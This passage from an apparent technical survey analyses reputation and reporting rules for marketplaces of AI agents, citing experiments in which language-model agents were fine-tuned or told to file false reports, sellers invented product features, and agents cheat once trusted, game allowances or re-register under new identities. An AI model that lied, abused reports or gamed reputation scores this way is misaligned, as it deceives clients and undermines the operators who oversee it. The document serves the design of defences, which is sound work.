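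| Environment | Misaligned agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising | Prompted to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
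| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Prompted to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Prompted to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Hinted to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
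| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and beat RepVote in 10. Backfire was best in five settings, all with agents that had a hint or an instruction to abuse reports. When misaligned agents lie constantly, a rule that removes liars removes the misaligned agents. With fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire did worse than chance because it also removed honest agents after a single rejected report. Backfire's average over the twelve settings is still higher than EscRepVote's, at 3.03 against 2.76 (own calculation). EscRepVote, the escalating rule, suits an operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect, because its result never fell below 1.77.

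The checking model used fewer tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, under EscRepVote than under Checked in eight settings. Its token use under EscRepVote ranged from 0.63 to 1.71 times that under Checked. Under Backfire, it used fewer tokens than under Checked in nine settings.

The evidence for k = 3 is weaker. Ye and Steinhardt tried k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 under the escalating rule in nine settings, with four seeds each. k = 3 was best in six settings and k = 1 in none, but with chatbots prompted to win, k = 3 was the worst of the four. Scores also varied a lot between experiments. With fine-tuned advertisers, k = 3 scored 3.40 in this test and 2.76 in the main experiment. That difference of 0.64 is larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote in the main experiment, which was 0.46. Ten wins in twelve settings suggest that escalation helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.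 Ye and Steinhardt analysed the plain k-times rule mathematically but did not test it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed multiple would have done as well.

### Honest reporters after round 15

An agent that files one report per round has filed only 15 by the end of a run. If one of them is false, its score is 0.80 under the escalating rule with k = 3. A deployed agent could file thousands of reports. The following figures are for an honest reporter with exactly 5 per cent of its reports turning out false (own calculation).

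| Reports filed | Errors | Equal weights | Three times | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Under the escalating rule, the reporter falls below the 0.67 threshold at its sixth error, on report 120. Real errors cluster, so about 38 per cent of such reporters are below the threshold after 100 reports, and about 79 per cent after 200. An agent with 10 per cent errors falls below it at about 30 reports, and one with 1 per cent errors at about 3,300 (own calculation).

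The error rate may be higher than 5 per cent. A report counts as valid only if the small checking model finds a clear violation, so the model's mistakes count against honest reporters too. Even GPT-5 mini's verdicts differed from those of a more expensive judge for 11 to 19 per cent of the agents, depending on the environment.

The system doesn't remove an agent for a low reporting score, so the immediate harm is limited. But four agents with scores of 0.20 must report the same target to start a check that one newcomer could start alone. A community of experienced, mostly accurate reporters would gradually lose its ability to enforce anything. Each reporter would also gain by returning under a new identity with a score of 0.67. Prost argues that, in general, penalties larger than rewards work only if new identities cost something.

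Ye and Steinhardt state that their mathematical analysis does not cover checker errors or agents that adapt to their current score. Their proof that every mixed reporter's score goes to zero is correct, but it applies to honest mistakes as much as to lies. This would be a serious defect for an operator who uses the score to decide which agents may work, and not just whose reports to check.

### Fading old errors

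Letting old errors fade does not repair the rule if credit for true reports never fades. The penalty stops growing while the credit keeps accumulating, so the score of every agent that mixes true and false reports eventually approaches 1. With a retention factor of δ = 0.9 on errors alone, an agent that lies half the time is back above 0.67 after about 200 reports (own calculation).

Fading both v and f, as the beta rule does with its two counts, works better. The escalating formula then uses the faded counts, which cannot grow without limit, so the score settles. The table (own calculation, k = 3) shows where it settles for two kinds of reporter. It also shows the largest share of false reports an agent can sustain with an average record at or above the threshold.

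| Retention factor δ | Score with 5% errors | Score with 50% false reports | Largest sustainable share of false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fading | falls to 0 | falls to 0 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 5.1% |
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 12.8% |

Fading therefore repairs the rule, provided the designer matches δ to the honest error rate. At δ = 0.99, the honest reporter's average is just above the threshold, and chance clusters of errors would push it below that level more than 40 per cent of the time. At δ = 0.9, the honest reporter is much safer, but a deliberate liar can keep up nearly the same share of lies as under the plain three-times rule, where the limit was one in seven. A rule that uses only counts cannot distinguish an agent that errs in 5 per cent of its reports from one that lies in 5 per cent of them, so tolerating that rate of error also means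 tolerating that rate of lying.

Evidence should also fade per report rather than with elapsed time. Johnson fades good and bad evidence equally, which leaves an idle agent's score unchanged under the beta rule. Under the escalating rule, the penalty shrinks faster than the credit, so a bad score rises while the agent is idle. If the good and bad counts of the honest reporter with 1,000 reports both halved during a break, its score would rise from 0.20 to 0.33 (own calculation).

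### An allowance for expected errors

Another repair is to charge nothing for errors up to the rate expected of honest agents. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, use such an allowance in a simulated marketplace where language models write product listings and tend to invent product features. The platform cannot verify the listings and sees only the rate of customer complaints, D, which includes complaints from satisfied buyers. The penalty on a seller's score r is

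c(1 + ar) · max(0, D − τ)

where c sets the overall strength and τ is the allowance. The factor 1 + ar makes penalties harsher for sellers with high scores, because buyers examine trusted sellers' claims less closely and complain less often for the same amount of lying. To set τ, the platform estimates the complaint rate of honest sellers from the low end of the rates it observes and adds a margin. In the experiments, τ was about 0.075.

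Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a constant penalty, 96 per cent under the beta rule and two other standard methods, and 89 per cent under the same rule without the allowance. In the simulations, 30 sellers competed over five rounds, repeated across 30 markets and four models.

Sellers can exploit an allowance by lying only as much as it permits. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller who did this perfectly would cause consumer harm of 0.023, on a scale where 1 means that every buyer makes a choice they would not have made with true information. The figure rises to 0.125 if mistaken complaints become four times as common. Language models instructed to exploit the allowance misjudged it, lied far too much and lost their reputation.

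The same idea fits the escalating rule. Suppose false reports carry no penalty until they exceed 7.5 per cent of an agent's total, and the penalty escalates only for those above that limit. After 1,000 reports, the honest reporter with 5 per cent errors scores almost 1, and an agent with 20 per cent false reports scores 0.03 (own calculation). Unlike fading, the allowance keeps the full penalty for persistent liars who exceed the limit, but it lets every agent keep lying without penalty below it. Neither paper tests this combination.

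The penalty also has to affect the agent's decisions. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a falling score alone hardly changed how much the sellers lied. They lied less when the platform also sent a short note after each fall telling them to review their recent changes. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the share of invented features fell by about 0.6 in the two models that lied most. Johnson notes that many agents remember nothing between interactions and so may not know about an earlier sanction. He concludes that the system has to enforce sanctions directly, by restricting access. His protocol also includes a procedure for separating malfunction from malice, but the simulation did not test the protocol's graduated sanctions.

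### Separate rates for gains and losses

A moving average can penalise bad conduct more by using a higher decay rate for bad ratings than for good ones. Dynamic Reputation Filtering, which Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, propose for choosing members of a team of language-model agents, provides for this with two coefficients. The agents rate each other's solutions, and ratings from agents with better reputations count for more. If the resulting task score q reaches a set threshold, the agent's reputation changes as in the first line, and otherwise as in the second:

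R′ = R + αq(1 − R)

R′ = R − βqR

Here α is the reward coefficient, and β is the penalty coefficient rather than the discount factor. Both are 0.1 by default, which makes the rule a moving average whose decay rate is 0.1 times the task score. The system then picks agents by reputation and cost, with a bonus for agents it has rarely tried.

The penalty formula as printed deducts less reputation for worse work, which contradicts the paper's description. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for a task score (q) of 0.5, but only 0.005 for a score of 0.1 and nothing for a score of 0. Replacing q with 1 − q in the second line of the formula would give losses of 0.025, 0.045 and 0.05 (own calculation). Anyone implementing the method should make this change or check which version the experiments used.

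Lou and colleagues tested the method with teams drawn from 6, 12 or 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-R1 with prompts that told them to perform at low, medium or high ability. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the method solved 84.3, 86.5 and 92.9 per cent at the first attempt, against 80.2, 83.1 and 88.3 per cent for DyLAN, the next best system. On logic puzzles from the BigBench collection, it solved 64.6, 65.9 and 70.5 per cent, against DyLAN's 62.5, 64.4 and 66.2. It also had a lower average cost per task on the programming problems, 0.71 to 0.76 against 0.81 to 0.86, though these costs were based on random numbers assigned to the agents, not real prices. The results suggest that filtering by reputation helps when some agents are told to answer badly. Lou and colleagues report no comparison of different coefficients, so the results are little help in deciding how hard to penalise.

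*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents that both cooperate and compete, makes trust fall three times as fast as it rises, and one defection can erase in 5 steps what took 25 steps to build. The ratio comes from research on how people, including consumers, lose trust, which doesn't show that it suits scoring software.

In the running example, a ratio of three to one means a decay rate of 0.1 for good ratings and 0.3 for bad ones. The long-run average score follows the same formula as the k-times rule. The table compares these unequal rates with equal rates, using the hiring line of 0.7 (own calculation).

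| | Equal rates (0.1 and 0.1) | Three to one (0.1 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, honest agent with 10% mistaken bad ratings | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Share of rounds the honest agent spends below 0.7 | about 1% | about 37% |
| Average score, constant cheat with 20% mistaken good ratings | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Share of dishonest acts in the build-and-exploit cycle, correct ratings | 33% | 16% |

The harsher three-to-one rule halves cheating by an agent that cheats whenever its reputation is above the hiring line and then rebuilds it. But the gap between an agent that is always honest and one that always cheats shrinks slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67, because mistaken ratings hurt the honest agent more than the penalty hurts the cheat. An operator who adopts this rule therefore also has to lower the hiring line or reduce mistaken ratings, or honest agents will be locked out in more than a third of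 rounds.

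## How much reputation must count in the payoff for honesty to pay

Decay rates and penalties determine how far a bad act lowers an agent's score. The drop deters the agent only if it values its score, and the reputation weight w measures how much it does. The smallest w that makes honesty pay depends on the decay rate, the agent's patience and the accuracy of the ratings. A weight far above that minimum can make agents behave worse.

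### The honesty condition

In the running example, cheating gains the agent g = 0.3 at once and lowers its later scores by λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on. Valued at w per unit of score and discounted by β per round, the total loss is

wβλ + wβ²λ(1 − λ) + wβ³λ(1 − λ)² + …

Each term is β(1 − λ) times the one before, so the series adds up to

loss = wβλ / (1 − β(1 − λ))

Honesty pays if this loss is at least g. Solving for w gives the smallest sufficient weight:

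w ≥ g(1 − β(1 − λ)) / (βλ)

With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the reputation lost through one bad act lowers the payoff by 0.09w/0.19, or about 0.47w, so w must be at least 0.63. The last column of the table (own calculation) is based on the assumption that honest acts get a good rating 95 per cent of the time and dishonest acts 25 per cent.

| Decay rate λ | Loss from one bad act | Smallest w, correct ratings | Smallest w, noisy ratings |
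|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08w | 3.63 | 5.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.47w | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.82w | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The condition covers permanent cheating as well as a single lapse. Take an agent with a perfect score and w = 0.633. If it is always honest, its payoffs are worth 6.33 today. If it always cheats, it gets 3 from cheating and 3.33 from its fading reputation, for the same total of 6.33 (own calculation). The totals are equal because the payoff rises in a straight line with the score, so each bad act reduces later payoffs by the same amount whatever the agent did before. An agent that plans ahead always cheats if the weight is below the minimum and never cheats if it is above.

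Slow decay requires a larger weight because most of the loss comes late, when it is discounted more. This effect is smaller for more patient agents, who have a higher β. With β = 0.99, the minimum weight is 0.60 at λ = 0.01 and 0.33 at λ = 0.1. With β = 0.5, it is 30.3 at λ = 0.01 and 3.3 at λ = 0.1. As β approaches 1, the minimum approaches g at every decay rate, because a rating's effects on later scores always add up to 1 (own calculation).

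Noise raises the minimum reputation weight because it narrows the gap in expected ratings between honest and dishonest conduct. In the table the gap is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7, the same as in the earlier examples, so the minimum at λ = 0.1 is 0.63/0.7, or 0.90. Halving both error rates in the table would lower the minimum to 0.75 (own calculation), so better checking can substitute for a larger weight.

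Some marketplaces average the last n ratings instead. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* suggests ways to choose n so that truthfulness is the seller's best policy over the widest range of parameters. In the running example, a window of 19 ratings is as noisy as a moving average with λ = 0.1, but it requires a reputation weight of 0.73 instead of 0.63 (own calculation). The moving average requires less weight because the newest rating makes up 10% of it, compared with about 5% of the window's average, and an impatient agent cares most about the next few rounds.

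### When the loss depends on the current score

It is a strong assumption that payoff rises in a straight line with reputation. If clients treat all agents above the hiring threshold of 0.7 alike, an agent with a perfect score can cheat once and lose nothing, however much a job is worth. For the honesty condition to hold at every score, each increase in score must raise the payoff.

Unequal decay rates also make the reputation lost by a bad act depend on the agent's score. With rates of 0.1 for good ratings and 0.3 for bad ones, a bad act leaves an agent with a perfect score 0.3 lower than an honest act would, but an agent at zero only 0.1 lower. A weight of 0.41 is enough to keep a perfect scorer honest, compared with 0.63 under equal rates, but keeping agents honest at every score still takes 0.63. At w = 0.5, an agent that drops below about 0.49 does best to cheat from then on (own calculation,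 assuming correct ratings).

*Reputation in Markets*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Wolitzky (2024), presents a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn with a similar split. A firm can invest in quality, and customers learn about it only from occasional public events. If the events are breakdowns that reveal bad quality, firms with high reputations invest and firms with low ones don't. The pattern reverses if the events are breakthroughs that reveal good quality. An operator that publishes only failures should therefore expect effort to be weakest among low scorers.

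### Why added-up scores reverse the effect of decay

Under the accumulated sum, S′ = δS + s, a bad act costs the agent one whole point in the next round. The shortfall then shrinks to δ, δ² and so on, so the loss is

loss = wβ / (1 − βδ)

Slower forgetting makes the loss larger here (higher δ) but smaller under the moving average (lower λ). Both results are correct, and the difference comes from the units, as the next table shows for β = 0.9 and g = 0.3 (own calculation).

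| Retention factor δ = 1 − λ | Smallest w per unit of average | Smallest w per unit of sum | Highest possible sum | Reputation income of a spotless agent at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.63 | 0.036 | 100 | 3.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.37 |

Whether slow or fast forgetting seems better at deterring cheating depends on what the operator holds fixed. If the operator pays 0.05 per point of an accumulated sum, this deters cheating at δ = 0.99 but not at δ = 0.9, where forgetting is faster. However, a spotless agent then earns 5 per round at δ = 0.99 and only 0.5 at δ = 0.9. If the operator instead fixes a spotless agent's earnings at, say, 1 per round, this deters cheating at δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5 but not at δ = 0.99, whether reputation is an average or a sum.

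Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about decay when one holds the payoff per reputation point constant and the other holds the payoff for a perfect score constant. Differences in rating scale cause the same confusion. With ratings of +1 and −1, replacing a good rating with a bad one lowers reputation by two points instead of one, which halves the required weight. Comparing weights from different systems requires converting them into a common quantity, such as the difference in payoff per round between an agent with a perfect record and one that always cheats.

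### Where the weight comes from

An operator can set part of w directly, through voting weight, as in Johnson's design, or through access and deposits, as in the policy engine of Chishti and colleagues. The rest of w comes from clients, who may give agents with high scores more work or pay them more.

A deposit that an agent forfeits after a bad rating reduces the reputation weight needed to deter cheating. With the noisy ratings above and λ = 0.1, a deposit of 0.1 per act lowers the minimum w from 0.90 to 0.69. A deposit of 0.43 deters cheating on its own. Honest agents would still lose their deposit after 5 per cent of their acts because of mistaken ratings (own calculation).

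The part that clients contribute depends on what they believe. The worker model of Hörner and Lambert follows the career-concerns framework of the economist Bengt Holmström, which Wolitzky also sets out. In Holmström's model, the worker raises effort until the cost of a little more equals the discounted sum of the later wage increases it brings. The honesty condition rests on the same reasoning. Those wage increases shrink towards zero as employers become certain of the worker's ability, but they stay positive in the long run if ability keeps changing.

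Reputation can also have no effect on the payoff because of what clients believe. In a model by Mailath and Samuelson, a competent firm can choose costly effort, an inept one cannot, and customers pay for the quality they expect. If customers expect effort from competent firms and its cost is low enough, a good reputation raises the price and effort is profitable. But in another equilibrium, customers expect no effort, pay nothing whatever the firm's reputation, and get no effort. A new agent marketplace could get stuck in this second equilibrium even if its score is accurate. An operator can avoid this by giving the score some consequence that doesn't depend on clients, such as access or deposits.

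To estimate w, a designer can measure how an agent's profit per round changes with its score. Comparing high and low scorers overstates w, because more capable agents would earn more even if nobody published a score. A designer can get a better estimate by comparing agents just above and just below a boundary where the displayed score rounds up, or by varying the display at random. Profit is the right measure because extra jobs also bring extra costs.

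Suppose an agent does one job a day, and a comparison of this kind shows that clients pay $4 more per job at a score of 0.9 than at 0.8. Then w is $40 per unit of score. If skipping the tests saves the agent $15, w is 2.7 times the gain from dishonesty. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the agent needs a ratio of at least 2.1 to stay honest if ratings are correct, and at least 3.0 with the noisy ratings above (own calculation), so it would stay honest only in the first case.

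*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) reports that California car owners were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm where their vehicle had passed its emissions test than to one where it had failed. Demand also responded to a firm's failure rate across all customers. These estimates measure how much business a firm's record brings in, but calculating w would also require the profit on each inspection.

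Reputation can keep an agent honest only if the agent also takes its future payoff into account. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, language-model sellers hardly changed how much they lied when only their score fell. With such agents, a large reputation weight w may influence the operator who writes the prompts without changing the agent's own choices.

### Evolutionary models with reputation in the payoff

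The honesty condition assumes an agent that plans, whereas evolutionary models assume agents that copy whichever neighbour is doing better, much as an operator might copy the configuration of a more profitable agent. Success in these models is called fitness, and some of the models include reputation directly in fitness.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, placed 2,500 agents on a 50-by-50 lattice. Each agent plays in its own group and in those of its neighbours. A cooperator pays 1 into each group's pot and a defector pays nothing. The pot is multiplied by a factor r. A share α of the result goes to all members equally, and the rest goes to members according to scores from their neighbours. Fitness is

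F = π(1 + b(R − R̄)/20)

where π is the agent's payoff, R its reputation, R̄ the population's average reputation and b the intensity of the reputation effect. The paper writes this intensity as β, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor. Reputation is a running sum of neighbours' scores without decay, kept between 0 and 20.

The simulations ran for 3,000 steps, with ten runs per setting. With half the pot shared equally (α = 0.5) and no reputation effect (b = 0), cooperation appeared only when r was above 2.7, and raising b lowered this threshold. Sharing less of the pot equally also lowered it. At b = 0.5, the threshold fell from 3.4 to 2.0 as α fell from 1 to 0.6. When nearly everything was shared equally, cooperation failed even with a large b. At r = 3, cooperators spread with α = 0.75 and b = 0.6 but died out with α = 0.95.

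Li and colleagues explain that under equal sharing, cooperators have no payoff advantage for reputation to amplify. The formula also multiplies their losses. A lone cooperator in a group of five at r = 3 contributes 1 and gets back 0.6. If its payoff over all its groups is negative, an above-average reputation lowers its fitness further (own calculation). A designer who wants a good record to protect honest agents in a bad environment should add the reward to the payoff, as the running example does, instead of multiplying the payoff by it.

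Isolated free-riders also lose little reputation under the scoring rule. A defector's score from each neighbour is minus the share of defectors in that neighbour's group, so a lone defector among cooperators in groups of five loses only 0.2 points per round on a 20-point scale (own calculation). Although it also loses its performance pay for the round, some defectors survived inside large cooperative clusters in the simulations, perhaps partly because they lost so little reputation.

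*Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds reputation to the payoff. Fitness is mΠ + (1 − m)r, where Π is the payoff and r is now reputation on a scale from 0 to 2, so the reputation weight is 1 − m. Cooperation raises reputation and defection lowers it, and these changes double when the two partners act differently. Agents count as high-reputation if their reputation is above the population's average. Two high-reputation agents play a high-value game, two low-reputation agents play a low-value game, and a mixed pair plays the high-value game with probability p.

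The model also had 2,500 agents. Cooperation dropped sharply once m, the weight on payoff, passed about 0.4 on a square lattice and about 0.25 on a small-world network, which has shortcuts between distant agents. To avoid this drop, the weight on reputation had to be at least about 1.5 times the weight on payoff on the lattice and 3 times on the small-world network (own calculation). Cooperation survived at higher m when p was higher, meaning that mixed pairs played the high-value game more often. With p = 0.9, the average reputation on the small-world network fell steeply only when m was between 0.7 and 0.8. The starting distribution of reputations made little difference.

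Part of the gap between the two networks may again come from the scales of payoff and reputation. Agents on the small-world network had ten neighbours on average, compared with four on a standard square lattice. If payoffs are summed over neighbours while reputation is capped at 2, the same m makes reputation count for less on the small-world network. The 1 − m in the formula also leaves out part of reputation's effect, since a high score gives access to better games.

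In both models, a heavier reputation weight helped cooperation. Neither model could show harm from too much weight, because ratings follow conduct without error and agents could earn a good reputation only by cooperating. A designer could not copy the weights from either model into a marketplace, because they depend on the size of the payoffs and the number of neighbours.

### The case against a very large weight

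A larger w raises the reward for a good rating, however the agent obtains it. With λ = 0.1, turning one bad rating into a good one is worth 0.43 to the agent at w = 0.90 and 2.37 at w = 5 (own calculation). The value at w = 5 is nearly eight times the gain from cheating, and an agent would give up as much as that to flatter a client, bribe one or argue a complaint away.

An agent that gives reputation too much weight would also avoid difficult work. Suppose an honest agent with a score of 0.95 can take a hard job that pays 0.3 and has a 60 per cent chance of a good rating. If refusing leaves its score unchanged, taking the job lowers the reputation part of its payoff by 0.17w on average. It therefore refuses once w is above 1.81 (own calculation), and clients with hard problems cannot find an agent. Since the agent cheats when w is below 0.90, the useful weights in this example lie between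 0.90 and 1.81. Comparing agents only on jobs of similar difficulty would raise the upper limit.

Giving reputation more weight cannot help when honest conduct gets a worse rating than dishonest conduct. The gap in the honesty condition is then negative, so raising w strengthens the incentive to be dishonest. Hubbard's inspectors faced something close to this, because customers rewarded them for passing cars and an honest inspector has to fail some. Two economic models show that honest conduct can damage a reputation even when clients want only good service and draw correct conclusions from what they see.

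### Advisers who avoid looking biased

Suppose a company asks an agent which of two products to buy, and knows that some agents secretly work for the maker of product 1. An honest agent has good evidence that product 1 is better. Recommending product 1 makes the honest agent look biased.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses this problem using an adviser who sees a signal of whether the right answer is 0 or 1. The signal is correct with a probability between one half and 1. The adviser is either good, and wants what the client wants, or biased, and always pushes towards 1. The client acts on the advice, finds out the right answer, updates its belief about the adviser and then consults the adviser once more. The adviser cares about its reputation only because it wants the client to listen the second time.

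In every equilibrium where advice carries information, biased advisers say 1 more often than good ones, so saying 1 lowers an adviser's reputation even when 1 turns out to be right. In one example, the signal is correct three times in four, a biased adviser always says 1, and the client starts with a 0.50 probability that the adviser is good. Advice of 1 lowers that probability to 0.43 if the advice was right and to 0.20 if it was wrong. Advice of 0 raises it to 1.00 in both cases (own calculation from Morris's formulas).

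If the second decision matters enough, a good adviser who sees a 1 will say 0. Saying 0 is then only weak evidence that an adviser is good, and the biased adviser has less reason to say 1 because it has less effect on the client. Morris proves that when the second decision is important enough relative to the first, the client learns nothing from the first round of advice. With the numbers above, a good adviser stops being fully truthful once the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first (own calculation). The damage is therefore limited to decisions that are minor compared with what comes later, such as when an agent gives small pieces of advice on the way to a large contract.

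In Morris's model, concern for reputation makes biased advisers tone down their advice and helps clients find out who is biased. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost honesty depends on the parameters, so Morris doesn't conclude that clients should ignore reputation.

The argument fails under several conditions that a designer can check or create:

- The adviser can prove afterwards what evidence it had, or its evidence is perfect. Concern for reputation can then support the truth.
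- The client can commit to paying for accuracy, or to a rule for acting on the advice.
- Good advisers value telling the truth in itself, even when nobody believes them. This makes it more likely that they can set themselves apart.
- Biased advisers want the client to be wrong, instead of always favouring the same answer. Telling the truth then carries no reputational cost.

An agent comes close to meeting the first condition if it has to attach its test logs and sources to a recommendation, but not if it gives only a verdict.

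### Reputation that closes a market

In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), concern for reputation destroys all the value of a market. The long-lived party is a car mechanic who serves a new motorist each round. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did but not which ones the cars needed. A good mechanic wants what the motorist wants, and a bad one always replaces the engine. The right repair is worth u to the motorist, the wrong one is worth −c, where c is larger than u, and not hiring is worth 0.

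Suppose u = 1, c = 2 and motorists think that 1 mechanic in 100 is bad. A motorist who expects good mechanics to be honest will hire a mechanic if the chance that he is bad is at most two thirds. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, so motorists stop hiring him after eight in a row (own calculation). An honest mechanic will eventually, by chance, get eight cars in a row that need new engines.

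A good mechanic that has replaced seven engines in a row will do a needless tune-up on the next car, even if that car needs an engine. An honest repair would give the mechanic a payoff of 1 now and no more customers. The tune-up gives −2 now but proves that the mechanic isn't bad, and if motorists then always hire it, this brings in 9 with β = 0.9. The motorist can foresee the tune-up and doesn't hire after seven engines. Replacing the seventh engine would then lose the mechanic its customers, so it would do a tune-up there too, and the same reasoning applies to the sixth engine and so on back to the first customer.

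Wolitzky gives the level of patience at which this happens as β = (u + c)/(2u + c), or 0.75 in the example. If the mechanic is more patient than that, nobody hires it in any equilibrium in which motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that restriction some hiring is possible, but a good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as it becomes more patient. Patience therefore closes the market here, although it lowers the reputation weight needed for honesty in the honesty condition.

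*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) identifies two conditions that such markets share. First, clients can stay away, which leaves the long-lived party no chance to show what it is like. Second, any conduct that would attract clients can also look like the conduct of a bad type. Agent markets meet both conditions when clients see a list of past actions but never learn whether those actions were needed, as can happen with a security agent that recommends expensive fixes.

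The collapse does not occur if clients can reliably check whether the work was needed, since honest work then no longer looks bad. It also does not occur if enough agents always do the right thing regardless of their reputation. In the example, a third of all mechanics would be enough, even if all the others were bad (own calculation from Wolitzky's formula). Ely and colleagues show that a few such agents are not enough unless bad agents are much rarer still. Ely and Välimäki add that the loss is avoidable if clients also have long-run objectives. A company that hires the same agent every week is therefore in a better position than one-time users.

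Forgetting can also help, but a shorter record alone is not enough. In Sperisen's (2018) *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, motorists see only recent rounds. With a long window the market still fails, because bad signals stop motorists from hiring, and later motorists then don't hire either. With a short window the mechanic has no reason to distort its repairs, but only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions. Any window long enough to give motorists useful information brings the problem back. Showing each motorist a random sample of past rounds, with older rounds less likely to appear, does work in the model. The mechanic then can't be sure that one more engine replacement will drive away the next customer.

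## Agents that exploit a good reputation or start again under a new identity

The honesty condition assumes a fixed gain from cheating of 0.3 per round. In most markets the gain grows with reputation, because an agent with a better reputation gets larger jobs and handles more of other people's money. Suppose the gain were proportional to the score and reached 0.6 at a perfect score of 1. The minimum weight of 0.63 from the running example would then deter an agent with a score of 0.5, but deterring an agent with a perfect score would require twice that weight (own calculation). An agent can also escape a bad score by dropping its identity and registering a new one, which is easy when the agent is software.

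### More business, more to steal

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose standing consists of its score and the maturity of its record, which measures how much recent activity supports the score. Both lie between 0 and 1 and follow moving averages. Together they determine how much business clients entrust to the agent, which is none if either is zero. In the numerical examples, business volume is the square root of the product of score and maturity, so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum volume (own calculation).

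In each round, the agent either works honestly or cheats. An honest agent earns a fee on its volume and pays for the quality it delivers. It may also have to deposit a stake in proportion to its volume. An agent that cheats keeps a share of the volume, forfeits the stake, pays a cost to re-enter the market and continues from a lower standing. Leaving out the cost of quality, the payoffs in one round are

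honest: fv − aκv

cheating: (θ − κ)v − c

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v | volume of business in the round | at most 1 |
| f | fee per unit of volume | 0.1 |
| θ | share of the volume that a cheat can take | 0.5 |
| c | cost of re-entry | 0.05 |
| a | cost of tying up one unit of stake for a round | 0.05 |
| κ | stake per unit of volume | left open |

A better reputation raises v, which increases both the fees an honest agent can expect and the amount it could steal now. Gatta and colleagues call the value of cheating minus the value of staying honest the temptation. When reputation changes very slowly and there is no stake, temptation rises with reputation if θ is larger than f/(1 − β), and falls if it is smaller. Here θ is the gain from stealing from a unit of volume once, and f/(1 − β) is the value of earning the fee on it forever. With the example values, the two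 are equal at β = 0.8, so a better reputation reduces temptation for agents more patient than this and increases it for less patient ones (own calculation).

Rising temptation leads the agent to cheat only if the temptation climbs above zero. If the temptation starts low enough, honesty is still the better choice even when the agent is at its largest. Otherwise, the agent works honestly while it is small and cheats once it is large, when clients trust it most.

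### How large a stake has to be

If only the current round counts, cheating at the top volume V stops paying once the stake exceeds

κ = (θ − f − c/V) / (1 − a)

The example values give (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.37, so an agent that handles $10,000 of business in a round would have to lock up about $3,700.

This test leaves out the cost of honest work. If decent quality costs the agent 0.05 per round, the stake has to be 42 per cent. The test also assumes that every cheat forfeits its stake. If the platform catches only half of the cheats, the required stake rises to 78 per cent (own calculation).

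The largest omission is future outcomes, which the table adds for the limiting case where reputation changes only when an agent restarts. The table assumes that a restarted agent gets 1 per cent of the top volume (own calculation from Gatta and colleagues' formulas).

| Discount factor β | Without a stake, cheating pays if volume is above | Stake that prevents cheating at every volume |
|---|---|---|
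| 0 (only this round counts) | 0.13 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 14% |
| 0.9 | never | none |

Gatta and colleagues advise operators to set the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and offer the one-round threshold as one way to find it. For a patient agent, that threshold could be far too high. The table's figures, however, are too low, because they assume a limiting case in which an agent that restarts can never rebuild its reputation and honest agents spend nothing on quality.

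Whether cheating is profitable depends heavily on how quickly the agent can rebuild. Suppose β = 0.9 and an agent that cheats gets no business for some rounds, then returns to the top volume. Without a stake, cheating is profitable only if the agent misses four rounds or fewer (own calculation). Before deciding on a stake, an operator therefore needs to know how quickly a new agent can reach a large volume.

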